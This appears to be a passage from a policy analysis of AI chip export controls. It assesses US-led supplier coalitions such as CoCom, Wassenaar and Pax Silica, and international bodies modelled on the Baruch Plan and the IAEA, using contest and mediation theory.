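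Coverage fails because a real contestant, unlike the textbook one, can evade the rules and impose its own. Chinese companies have gone around the controls through third countries, and China has introduced restrictions of its own. BIS has responded by extending its rules, first to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in 2023, and then in November 2026 to five more countries and to the customers of foreign data centres. Each extension relies more on other governments' cooperation. Malaysia and Singapore are not contestants in the American sense, but they host the data centres, and a threat of import restrictions may not be enough to make them enforce the rules well.

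### What the chip firms want

The companies that sell the restricted chips have strong views on how much Washington should hold back China's AI effort. Nvidia earns more when the rules allow more sales, whatever the effect on the race. Grunewald notes that Nvidia's chief executive lobbied to sell more AI chips to China while insisting for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia's contacts with the government went beyond lobbying. One of its largest customers in South-East Asia was Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on, and that the Justice Department later took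 over the case. This shows how easily a supplier can reach its regulator, but it isn't evidence that the contact changed the result.

The 25 per cent charge creates a subtler form of influence. In Callander and colleagues' model, a leading firm pays a policymaker to keep its competitor out. Here the government earns money by letting the competitor in, and both it and Nvidia earn more when China buys more. A government that came to rely on this income would have a reason to keep B in the market and the race fairly close. At a guessed price of 25,000 dollars each, IFP's one million chips would bring the government about 6 billion dollars in total, which is probably too little to drive American policy by itself.

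The firms' influence has limits. Industry protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, and the January rule restored a market that Nvidia had lost. But the November rule came out even though it hurt Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia, and in December senators publicly questioned the company's chief executive about smuggling. American AI laboratories oppose the chipmakers on controls. Anthropic, for example, has campaigned for tighter ones. The government therefore gets advice from companies that profit from a high θ and companies that profit from a low one, and neither group is neutral.

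### Have the controls been worth it?

Supporters of the controls argue mainly that they give the United States more time. If Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until 2030, the United States will keep a large hardware advantage for the rest of the decade, and its laboratories could use part of that lead to make their systems safe.

One objection to the controls is that a sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only six to nine months in models. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, with the controls in force throughout. Supporters can reply that the lag would have been shorter still without the controls, and that part of China's progress came from smuggled chips and from imitating American models. Both replies are plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. A stronger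 reply is that computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how soon it can train one. A country that matches a rival's model six months later, with a seventh of the chips, may still have far fewer copies at work, and capability scores don't measure this difference.

Critics also argue that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Evidence from the 2007 export rule supports them on the direction of the effect, but the memory shortage makes the timing less worrying for Washington unless the race is long.

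A more practical objection is that China gets the chips anyway, so refusing to sell only enriches smugglers. By the earlier calculation, that argument works if leaks bring B's effective weight above about 0.69. This weight depends on how China's total supply, including leaks, compares with what it would buy in an open market, and Chinese companies with free access to Blackwell chips would surely have bought many more than they smuggled. Grunewald's estimate, which implies that leakage has almost doubled China's computing power, therefore doesn't show that leaks have reached that level. The million H200s that the January rule could allow would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. Licensed sales on that scale would add a lot to China's supply unless they mostly replaced smuggled chips, and Chinese buyers have little reason to give up Blackwell chips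 for older ones.

Supporters of the controls, then, have the stronger argument on hardware, but a weaker one on how the United States would use the time it gains. None of these rules requires an American laboratory to slow down, test more or spend anything on safety. Anthropic's delay in training its next model was voluntary. The controls currently make it easier for the United States to move at a safer pace, but they give no company a reason to do so.

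### A designer at home

The American government could supply that reason, because among its own companies it comes much closer to being a contest designer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete under its laws, and it is not trying to build a better model itself. It can demand records, inspect facilities and fine companies that disobey. Under the January rule, even Nvidia, the industry's most valuable supplier, has to disclose its American shipments, pay for independent testing and put American customers first to sell any H200s to China.

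A domestic rule could also pass the test of neutrality. A requirement that applied to every model above a certain level of capability would bind whichever company was in the lead at any time. A company that moved abroad to escape it might still need a licence for its chips. Commitment would remain a problem, since the companies have seen how quickly export rules change, but Congress could ease this by putting the requirement into law.

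Slowing the domestic contest is difficult because it takes place inside the international one. In the running example, A would lose its advantage if Washington halved the progress that its companies' money buys and did nothing about China. If a handicap had already halved the weight on B's effort, the same domestic rule would only return A to its original odds. Chip controls could therefore offset a slowdown at home, provided the handicap lasts as long as the domestic rule.

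## Testing a coalition that controls the chip supply

China gets around American chip controls mainly through companies in other countries, which resell restricted chips, rent them to Chinese customers or sell China competing machines. A coalition of the governments whose companies make chips and chipmaking equipment could close many of these routes. In *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, Kendler (2024), a Commerce Department official, reminded a House committee that Congress, in the law behind the controls, called multilateral controls the most effective.

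### Who holds the bottlenecks

An advanced AI chip needs design software, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon with light), a factory that can run those machines, and fast memory. A few companies dominate each step. *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that the supply chain has more than 50 points where a single region holds over 65 per cent of the world market. The table's 2020 shares come from *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), by CNAS, a Washington think tank. They will have shifted since, although the same countries still lead.

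| Step | Who dominates it | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD) | Huawei's output of computing power is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's |
| Lithography | Netherlands (ASML) | Near-monopoly |
| Chipmaking equipment as a whole | United States, Japan, Netherlands | A handful of firms had nearly two thirds of the market in 2020 |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | Mainly one company |
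| Memory | South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) | Two thirds of the market in 2020 |
| Rare earth refining | China | Almost 90 per cent |

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together lead every step except the last. If they acted jointly, China would have to replace most of the chain instead of one country's products. They could therefore push θ lower than the United States can alone and keep it there longer.

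How many countries have to cooperate depends on the product. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, so the Netherlands can withhold those by itself. Japanese companies also make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and American and Japanese companies compete in most other equipment. For these products, if one country refuses to sell, buyers mostly order from another, as Bonnet and colleagues found when the United States acted alone.

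### Why exporters undercut one another

García-Alonso and Hartley (2000), in *Export controls, market structure and international coordination*, model two governments whose companies sell the same kind of sensitive equipment. Each government cares about its company's profits and the danger of the equipment reaching a hostile buyer. The danger depends on the best equipment that anyone sells, so sales by one company do as much harm as sales by both.

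Suppose each company earns 10 if both governments allow only older equipment to be sold, and 12 if both also allow advanced equipment. If only one government allows advanced sales, its company earns 18 and the other earns 4. Each government puts the harm from an advanced sale at h, whichever company makes it.

| | The other government restricts | The other government allows sales |
|---|---|---|
| This government restricts | 10 | 4 − h |
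| This government allows sales | 18 − h | 12 − h |

Each government always does better by allowing sales if the other allows them, because the harm is already done. If the other restricts sales, it does better by restricting them too only when h is above 8. When h is between 2 and 8, both governments would be better off if they both restricted sales, but neither does. When h is above 8, the outcome is stable if both restrict or if neither does.

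Concern about security is therefore not enough to justify restricting sales. When h is 12, a government should restrict only if it thinks its partner is at least two thirds likely to do the same. When h is 20, a 40 per cent chance is enough. If a third exporter joined with the same figures, and a single sale still did all the harm, each partner would have to be about 82 per cent likely to restrict when h is 12. García-Alonso and Hartley add that exporters compete harder for each sale when there are more of them, which makes agreement even less likely.

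A government can't rely on its partner's promise to restrict chip supply, because the partner gains from the government's restraint whatever it plans to do itself, and so would make the promise either way. Such promises become more believable if each chip company has customers who won't switch to the other. Doubt about how much a partner cares can make cooperation impossible.

Existing export-control groups are voluntary and have no penalties, but García-Alonso and Hartley think these groups can still help. When members negotiate a list of controlled goods, they reveal what worries them. The Australia Group, whose members control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, went further in 1993 by adopting a "no-undercut" policy. If one member refuses a sale, another must consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer, which reduces members' fear of losing orders to one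 another.

### What a leak costs, and who pays

Suppose a coalition sets θ at 0.5 in the running example, and one member's sales bring it back up to 0.8. The leader's chance of winning falls from 80 to 71 per cent, and total effort rises from 24 to 30.6. This leaves both a member that wants A to win and a member that worries about racing worse off.

Suppose three allies outside the race each value A's victory at 5, and the sales are worth 1 to the ally that makes them. Each ally loses 0.43 from the fall in A's chance of winning, so the seller still gains 0.57 overall. Together, the three allies lose 1.29 and gain only 1. An ally acting alone would give up the sales only if it valued A's victory about twelve times as much as the sales.

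The leak cuts A's net winnings by 13, from 64 to 51. B spends only 10.2 in total, so A could pay the seller for its entire trade with B and still come out ahead. At least in this example, a leader can therefore afford to compensate its allies for restricting sales, though Washington has relied more on pressure than on compensation.

The allies also disagree about what θ should be. Suppose an ally's companies keep a fifth of everything A and B spend as profit, and w is what the ally thinks A's victory is worth. The ally's payoff is

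w·p + 0.2 × 150·p·(1 − p)

where p is A's chance of winning. The payoff is highest when p = ½ + w/60, and each p corresponds to one weight.

| Value the ally puts on A's victory | A's chance of winning under the ally's preferred rule | Preferred θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 67% | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.67 |
| 30 or more | As near 100% as possible | As near 0 as possible |

An ally with no favourite wants to level the contest, as in the textbook case, because that makes both customers spend the most. If w is below 10, the ally would rather help B than handicap it. Contest theory usually assumes a designer who gains from the contestants' effort, and chip suppliers fit this assumption better than any other actor in the AI race. A safety-minded designer should therefore worry about suppliers that are neutral but want revenue.

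### CoCom and its successor

The longest-running coalition of this kind was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, including Japan. No treaty bound the members, who agreed on lists of goods and enforced them under their own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the others' unanimous consent.

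CoCom's members disagreed over how much trade to give up. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, including companies that used American technology under licence. European governments refused, and the administration dropped the sanctions within months. In the same decade a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment, which American officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members no longer had a common target, and they dissolved CoCom in 1994.

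CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia as a founding member. Goswami notes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can block an addition to its control lists. Unanimity made sales difficult under CoCom, but under Wassenaar it makes new restrictions difficult and leaves each government to decide on its own sales. As of 2000, Wassenaar's members had discussed a no-undercut policy without agreeing to one.

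In 2002, US congressional auditors judged American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China ineffective. According to CNAS, the main reason was that European and Japanese companies kept selling China machines less than two generations behind the best. A country that restricts exports alone can also lose market share. American companies had about 75 per cent of the world satellite market before Washington tightened its export rules in 1998, and less than half by 2012. CNAS thinks the tighter rules probably contributed, though foreign satellite makers were improving anyway.

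### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The current coalition began with a few governments copying one another's rules. After the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, the Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines and Japan required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, both in 2023. Neither country named China in its rules, though both acted under American pressure to restrict exports to China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there.

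This partial alignment left a lot of trade in place. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would extend the limits to more DUV machines and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to the equipment of any that had not.

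In the exporters' game, the bill would remove the profit from undercutting. A government that allowed sales could no longer expect its company to make them, so its partners would have less reason to fear losing orders. But the Dutch government has responded much as European governments did in 1982. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Sjoerdsma first wants to get the bill out of the annual American defence budget law, because its sponsors have made it much more likely to pass by attaching it there.

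Dutch ministers have looked for allies too. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns about the bill on 30 November, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" shortly before a technology summit with France. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports both statements. The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and both it and the state news agency Xinhua have an obvious interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch and other European outlets report it as well. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

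The Dutch object on grounds of both sovereignty and money, and it is hard to tell how much each matters. Their strongest objection, made by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, is that limiting sales makes Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. The evidence on substitutes suggests that he is probably right, but replacing ASML's best machines would take much longer than replacing an ordinary component. Dassen also has a financial interest in the argument, because a third of ASML's revenue is at stake.

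### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration sorted countries into groups by how much American computing power each could have, instead of asking allies to restrict their own exports. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips without a licence, while arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. For every other country, officials would normally approve sales until it had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that.

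The rule was a direct response to leakage. A company in Malaysia could not pass on a million chips to China if Malaysia could never import that many. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models, those that took 10^26 or more computing operations to train. Companies from trusted countries could win approval to build data centres abroad if they met security conditions.

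But Washington drew up the groups itself. Only 10 of the EU's 27 member states were among the 18 exempt countries, so the rule divided the EU's single market, whose support the United States needed. Countries in the middle group would have had to accept limits on their own AI industries to put others at a disadvantage in a race they were not part of.

In May 2025, days before most of the requirements would have applied, the Trump administration said that it intended to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. A year later, exporters were still asking which requirements had survived. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains why in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. In January 2025, BIS had moved an older requirement, covering sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, into the new rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was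 unclear whether the older requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS announced that it did, and in a stricter form, because an exporter can now violate it without knowing who owns the buyer. The announcement tightened control over sales to Chinese-owned companies, but allies still could not be sure what access they would have.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, the Trump administration's coalition to secure the supply chain for AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits signatories to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology, but sets no common export rule, list of goods or penalty for undercutting. The Elcano Royal Institute regards the declaration as a political message and says its main benefit to members is a better claim on American technology.

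The group has grown quickly. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026 (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026), and the EU signed the group's declaration the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan attended the June summit but did not sign (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026).

On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco that sets up five working groups and defines the technologies that deserve protection. It imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the two narrowest bottlenecks in the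 supply chain, did not sign.

Goswami sorts technology controls by how much of the supply the restricting countries control and how well they cooperate. The nuclear controls scored high on both and worked best. Where countries dominated supply but cooperated poorly, as with supercomputers, controls had moderate results because buyers could go through countries outside the group. The chip coalition currently looks more like the supercomputer case than the nuclear one.

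### Copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Supplier countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and both had been supplied for peaceful purposes.

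Under the proposal, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them and that worn-out chips had been destroyed. Manufacturers would also update the chips' built-in software to add security features. A chip could estimate its position by timing signals from several known points, which is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut itself down in a forbidden country. It could also need regular permission to keep working, or block connections to chips that are not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to stop all smuggling.

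"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes chip controls aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. For rival great powers it relies on deterrence, in which each state can sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate the others. Yet its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its licensed chips on to China. A tracking system that could stop terrorists could also handicap China, and the coalition's members would have to decide whether to use it that way.

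A coalition that controls the chip supply would be partisan if it restricted states for who they are rather than what they do, however fairly it treated its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lets a non-nuclear state buy controlled items if it accepts international safeguards, so its rule depends mainly on what the buyer does. China joined the group in 2004 and Russia is also a member, so rivals jointly restrict third parties whose weapons would worry them all. A chip coalition that excluded China in order to slow it down would restrict one of the competitors, and it would still restrict China if China and the United States exchanged strengths.

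Defenders of such a club can fairly reply that a partisan designer can still set the odds in the race, and that members need not be neutral toward a government they distrust. The objection that the club is partisan is stronger against the claim that China should accept it as a safety measure, as it accepted the nuclear one. A club that sold chips to any buyer who agreed to the same checks would have a better case, but someone both sides trust would have to do the checking.

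### Scoring the coalition on the five conditions

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Partly met | The coalition plainly leans towards the United States, but its members disagree about how far to handicap China |
| Instrument | Mostly met | China can't yet replace the best machines, chips or memory from outside the coalition |
| Information | Partly met | Machines are easy to track, but members have no shared record of where chips go |
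| Commitment | Not met | Nothing binds the members, and Washington changes its own rules often |
| Coverage | Not met | One contestant leads the coalition, and the other can retaliate or build a rival one |

The coalition's objective meets the test no better than that of the United States alone. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, introduced it with the words "we will win the AI race", according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Dutch want to keep a large customer and control over their own exports. Members with these aims can agree on a common rule, but it will probably be close to what the least willing member accepts.

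The coalition's main strength is its control over lithography machines. They are easier to track than chips because there are far fewer of them and they need regular servicing by the maker. By limiting that servicing, the MATCH Act could reduce the output of machines that China has already bought, which an ordinary export ban can't do.

A better-designed coalition could improve commitment more than any other condition. Under a rule like CoCom's, every member would have to consent before any of them sold a listed item, so Washington could not have allowed H200 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue without the consent of The Hague and Tokyo. American presidents would lose a source of leverage, which is probably one reason Washington has not proposed such a rule.

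Even then, the coalition's coverage would remain a weakness. China can respond with its rare earth controls, and Goswami points out that clubs become unstable when outsiders form their own, as China is trying to do in chips and AI. Countries that the coalition leaves out or puts on a quota are the most likely to join a rival club.

### Suppliers without the United States

A coalition of only the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be closer to the textbook designer. None of the four is a main contestant, and both contestants need what they make, since even Nvidia's best chips come from Taiwanese factories and contain Korean memory. These suppliers could restrict both sides, which Washington cannot credibly do.

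Raising prices might not cost the suppliers money. In the running example, a rule that halves what both contestants' money buys leaves their spending unchanged, so the suppliers would collect 33.3 for half as many chips. This depends on a fixed prize, and real buyers might spend less when prices rise, but a cartel's interest in high prices would at least align with a safety-minded designer's interest in a slower race.

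The obstacle is that the suppliers depend on the United States. Japan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and Taiwan relies on its support against China. American export rules also apply to foreign products made with even a small amount of American technology, so Washington can block many of the suppliers' sales. ASML's chief executive told investors in 2020 that the company was looking for non-American alternatives to some of its measuring tools to avoid export restrictions. The MATCH Act would give European and Japanese companies more reason to do the same, and each American part they replaced would weaken Washington's hold over them.

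## Testing an international body

China would accept checks more readily from an outsider than from a US-led coalition. The obvious outsider is an international body, such as a United Nations agency. It gains nothing if either the United States or China gets ahead, so it comes closer than any government to the neutral designer in contest theory. But it depends on states, including these two, for money, staff, access for its inspectors and enforcement of its penalties.

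Suppose such a body tries to reduce racing by limiting what each contestant may spend. In the running example, a cap of 10 on each side cuts total effort from 33.3 to 20. Both contestants spend up to the cap, so each wins half the time. B nets 15 instead of 5.6, while A nets 40 instead of 44.4. An equal cap therefore favours the follower, and the leader has reason to refuse this one. With a tighter cap of 5, both do better than they would without a cap. A nets 45 and B nets 20, because neither spends much on competing.

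The tighter cap needs an enforcer. If B obeys it, A can raise its effort to 17.4 and get a net payoff of 60.3. To deter this, the body must threaten A with a loss of at least 15.3, or about twice that if it catches only half of all violations. B would gain only 3.4 by cheating. The body therefore needs more power over A, the leader, than over B, but A is also the state whose opposition would harm it most.

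### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel. Countries could run harmless projects under licence.

The Baruch Plan built on a report by a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel, and inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. If an international authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

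The Soviet Union's first objection was that it would have to open its territory to the authority while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before controls were set up. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority in any new body, and the veto was its main protection against them. An authority that owned uranium and reactors would have decided how much nuclear industry the Soviet Union could have.

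These objections were about trust, and the plan's strong powers made them worse. Better terms might not have helped, since the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a body that owned the world's leading chips and data centres. The order of events would matter again, because American laboratories would still have the models they had already trained. Handing over the chips would keep China behind them unless the plan covered the models too.

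### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, inspects nuclear material instead of owning it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and the agency checks their records with visits, seals and cameras. These checks work much better on declared material than on hidden material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it.

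States also control the agency's resources. They fund its regular budget of roughly 400 million euros a year, with about a quarter coming from the United States. A state can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred some of the most experienced ones.

When the agency finds a violation, its board can cut off technical help and report the state to the Security Council, but any heavier punishment is up to governments. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

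The treaty also treats states unequally. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The agency therefore never oversaw the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated limits on their arsenals directly. An AI agency on the same model would inspect countries that are not yet in the AI race, but not the two that are.

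Even so, the contestants would have reason to support it. If a third state, C, joins the running example and values the prize at 50, total effort is 40. Keeping C out lowers total effort to 33.3 and raises A's net winnings from 36 to 44.4 and B's from 2 to 5.6. This may help explain why the two superpowers could draft the treaty together during their own arms race.

### Trading technology for restraint

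The states without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for accepting this arrangement. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the superpowers had agreed on a text that only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, so the final version also guarantees access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar trade could restrain a race for AI.

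In the model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other from then on. Ordinary knowledge is also valuable, and the leader profits most from knowledge the other state lacks.

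Without a deal, the states race until one wins or the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the deal, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends and the race begins. The leader is guaranteed first place and a partner that causes no accidents, while the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research.

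Paying the laggard in cash instead of sharing technology can fail. If the leader pays in instalments, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader keeps its word. In some cases only cash works, but sharing technology does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off.

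The gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether a deal is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept a deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader no longer worries enough to share its discoveries. Higher stakes can help, because a leader with little to lose from coming second will not share whatever the gap. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, the leader always prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, so no gap allows a deal. That may describe the present, since American companies already earn a lot from their newest models.

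In Stafford and Trager's model, a deal can sometimes survive cheating, whether the laggard does research in secret or, in a separate version, the leader hides its discoveries. In the second version, the leader shares a discovery on a fixed schedule, but a run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to share and end the deal.

They find the nuclear record encouraging, but it is mixed. President Kennedy warned of a rapid increase in the number of nuclear states, but there are only nine today. However, some of the studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The historian Dane Swango also denies that the United States meant the treaty to trade technology for restraint.

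The main difficulty for a contest designer is that the model contains no international body. Only the laggard's threat to resume racing enforces the deal. Stafford and Trager introduce an agency in their conclusion to help states reach bargains, share knowledge and support sanctions, but they concede that institutions can do little to impose rules on major powers. China would also have to accept second place in advance. Washington's current policy isn't this kind of deal, since it allows H200 chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue and asks for no restraint in AI research.

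### Whether the rivals would believe it

A body with no power to punish could still tell each side what the other is doing. In the running example, A spends less if it believes B has cut back. But A knows that a body that wants less racing would like A to believe this whether or not it is true.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) analyses the same problem in peace talks. One state must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would rather fight than accept the present situation. A mediator has some information about this. If the state believes the mediator's warning that the opponent will fight, it concedes more and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about peace would give that warning every time, so the state learns nothing from it. The state believes a mediator who shares its interests, because that mediator would also tell it when no concession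 was necessary.

The bias must be moderate, since a mediator who cared far more than the state about avoiding concessions would have a reason to lie in the other direction. Kydd's main examples come from two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but Argentina's leaders did not believe him, and Haig later admitted that his sympathies lay with Britain. In 1999 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms after talks with an envoy from Russia, a country friendly to Serbia. These two cases can't settle the matter, partly because NATO had already been bombing Serbia for months when Milosevic accepted.

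By this argument, Beijing would more readily believe that America was slowing down if a government friendly to China confirmed it, and Washington would want to hear about China from an ally. Each side would also have to tolerate a verifier friendly to the other. In Kydd's 2002 draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, a state accepts a mediator biased against it if refusing would look like weakness. The draft also shows that a credible mediator can make war more likely, because it sometimes tells a state to stand firm when that state was ready to concede.

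Bias doesn't help a mediator that is trying to build trust. Kydd (2006) finds that such a mediator fails if it favours one side or cares only about cooperation, though a reputation for honesty can partly make up for either problem. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators have more to lose by deceiving the parties, because their press is more likely to expose them. An AI agency would therefore do well to give both sides evidence they can check, such as chip counts and power readings, instead of asking them to trust its judgement.

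### Direct talks, mediation and arming

When states decide how heavily to arm, they take future negotiations into account. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that can each arm in secret at a cost. They then try to divide something valuable, and if they fail, they fight, which destroys part of it. Without talks, war breaks out only when both have armed.

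Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, an armed state beats an unarmed one three times in four, and arming costs 6 per cent of the prize. The formulas then give these results.

| | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks that settle one in ten disputes between armed states | 44% | 18% |
| The best possible mediator | 36% | 11% |

Direct talks backfire because the risk of war discourages states from arming. When talks reduce that risk, more states arm, and the extra arming more than cancels the benefit of the talks.

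A mediator avoids this by keeping what states tell it secret. Each state tells the mediator privately whether it has armed. The mediator sometimes proposes an equal split between an armed state and an unarmed one, and the armed state accepts because it can't tell whether its opponent is armed too. Unarmed states do better as a result, so fewer states arm. The mediator needs no army, budget or intelligence service.

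The mediator must sometimes walk away, because if it always settled disputes between armed states, unarmed ones would pretend to be armed to get better terms. In the example, it must let more than four in five of those disputes end in war. Kydd doubts that a real mediator who wanted peace could do this. Meirowitz and colleagues reply that successful mediators do build reputations for sticking to their procedures, and an experienced mediator from the Council of Europe told them that a credible threat to quit matters. An AI agency would find such a threat especially hard to carry out if it believed that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe.

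For AI, the equivalent of secret arming is capability that a state has not revealed. The model supports having an agency collect each side's results in confidence and never publish a ranking. The agency would be less useful where released models already show what each side can do. Meirowitz and colleagues also note that a mediator without independent information adds nothing when the only secret is a state's own cost of fighting. Their model begins with a dispute that the states want to settle, but neither the United States nor China has asked anyone to divide the gains from AI.

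### What exists in late 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence about AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to advice and discussion, so neither can change a state's chance of winning the race. The United States has also opposed anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

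The AI safety institutes, mostly government teams that test advanced models, have more technical skill. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes can measure a model's abilities, as the American and British ones did with Kimi K3, but they can't reduce how much progress a developer gets for its money. Their published results may still affect how hard states compete, and news of a narrow gap could intensify the race. One of the governments behind the institutes is also a competitor.

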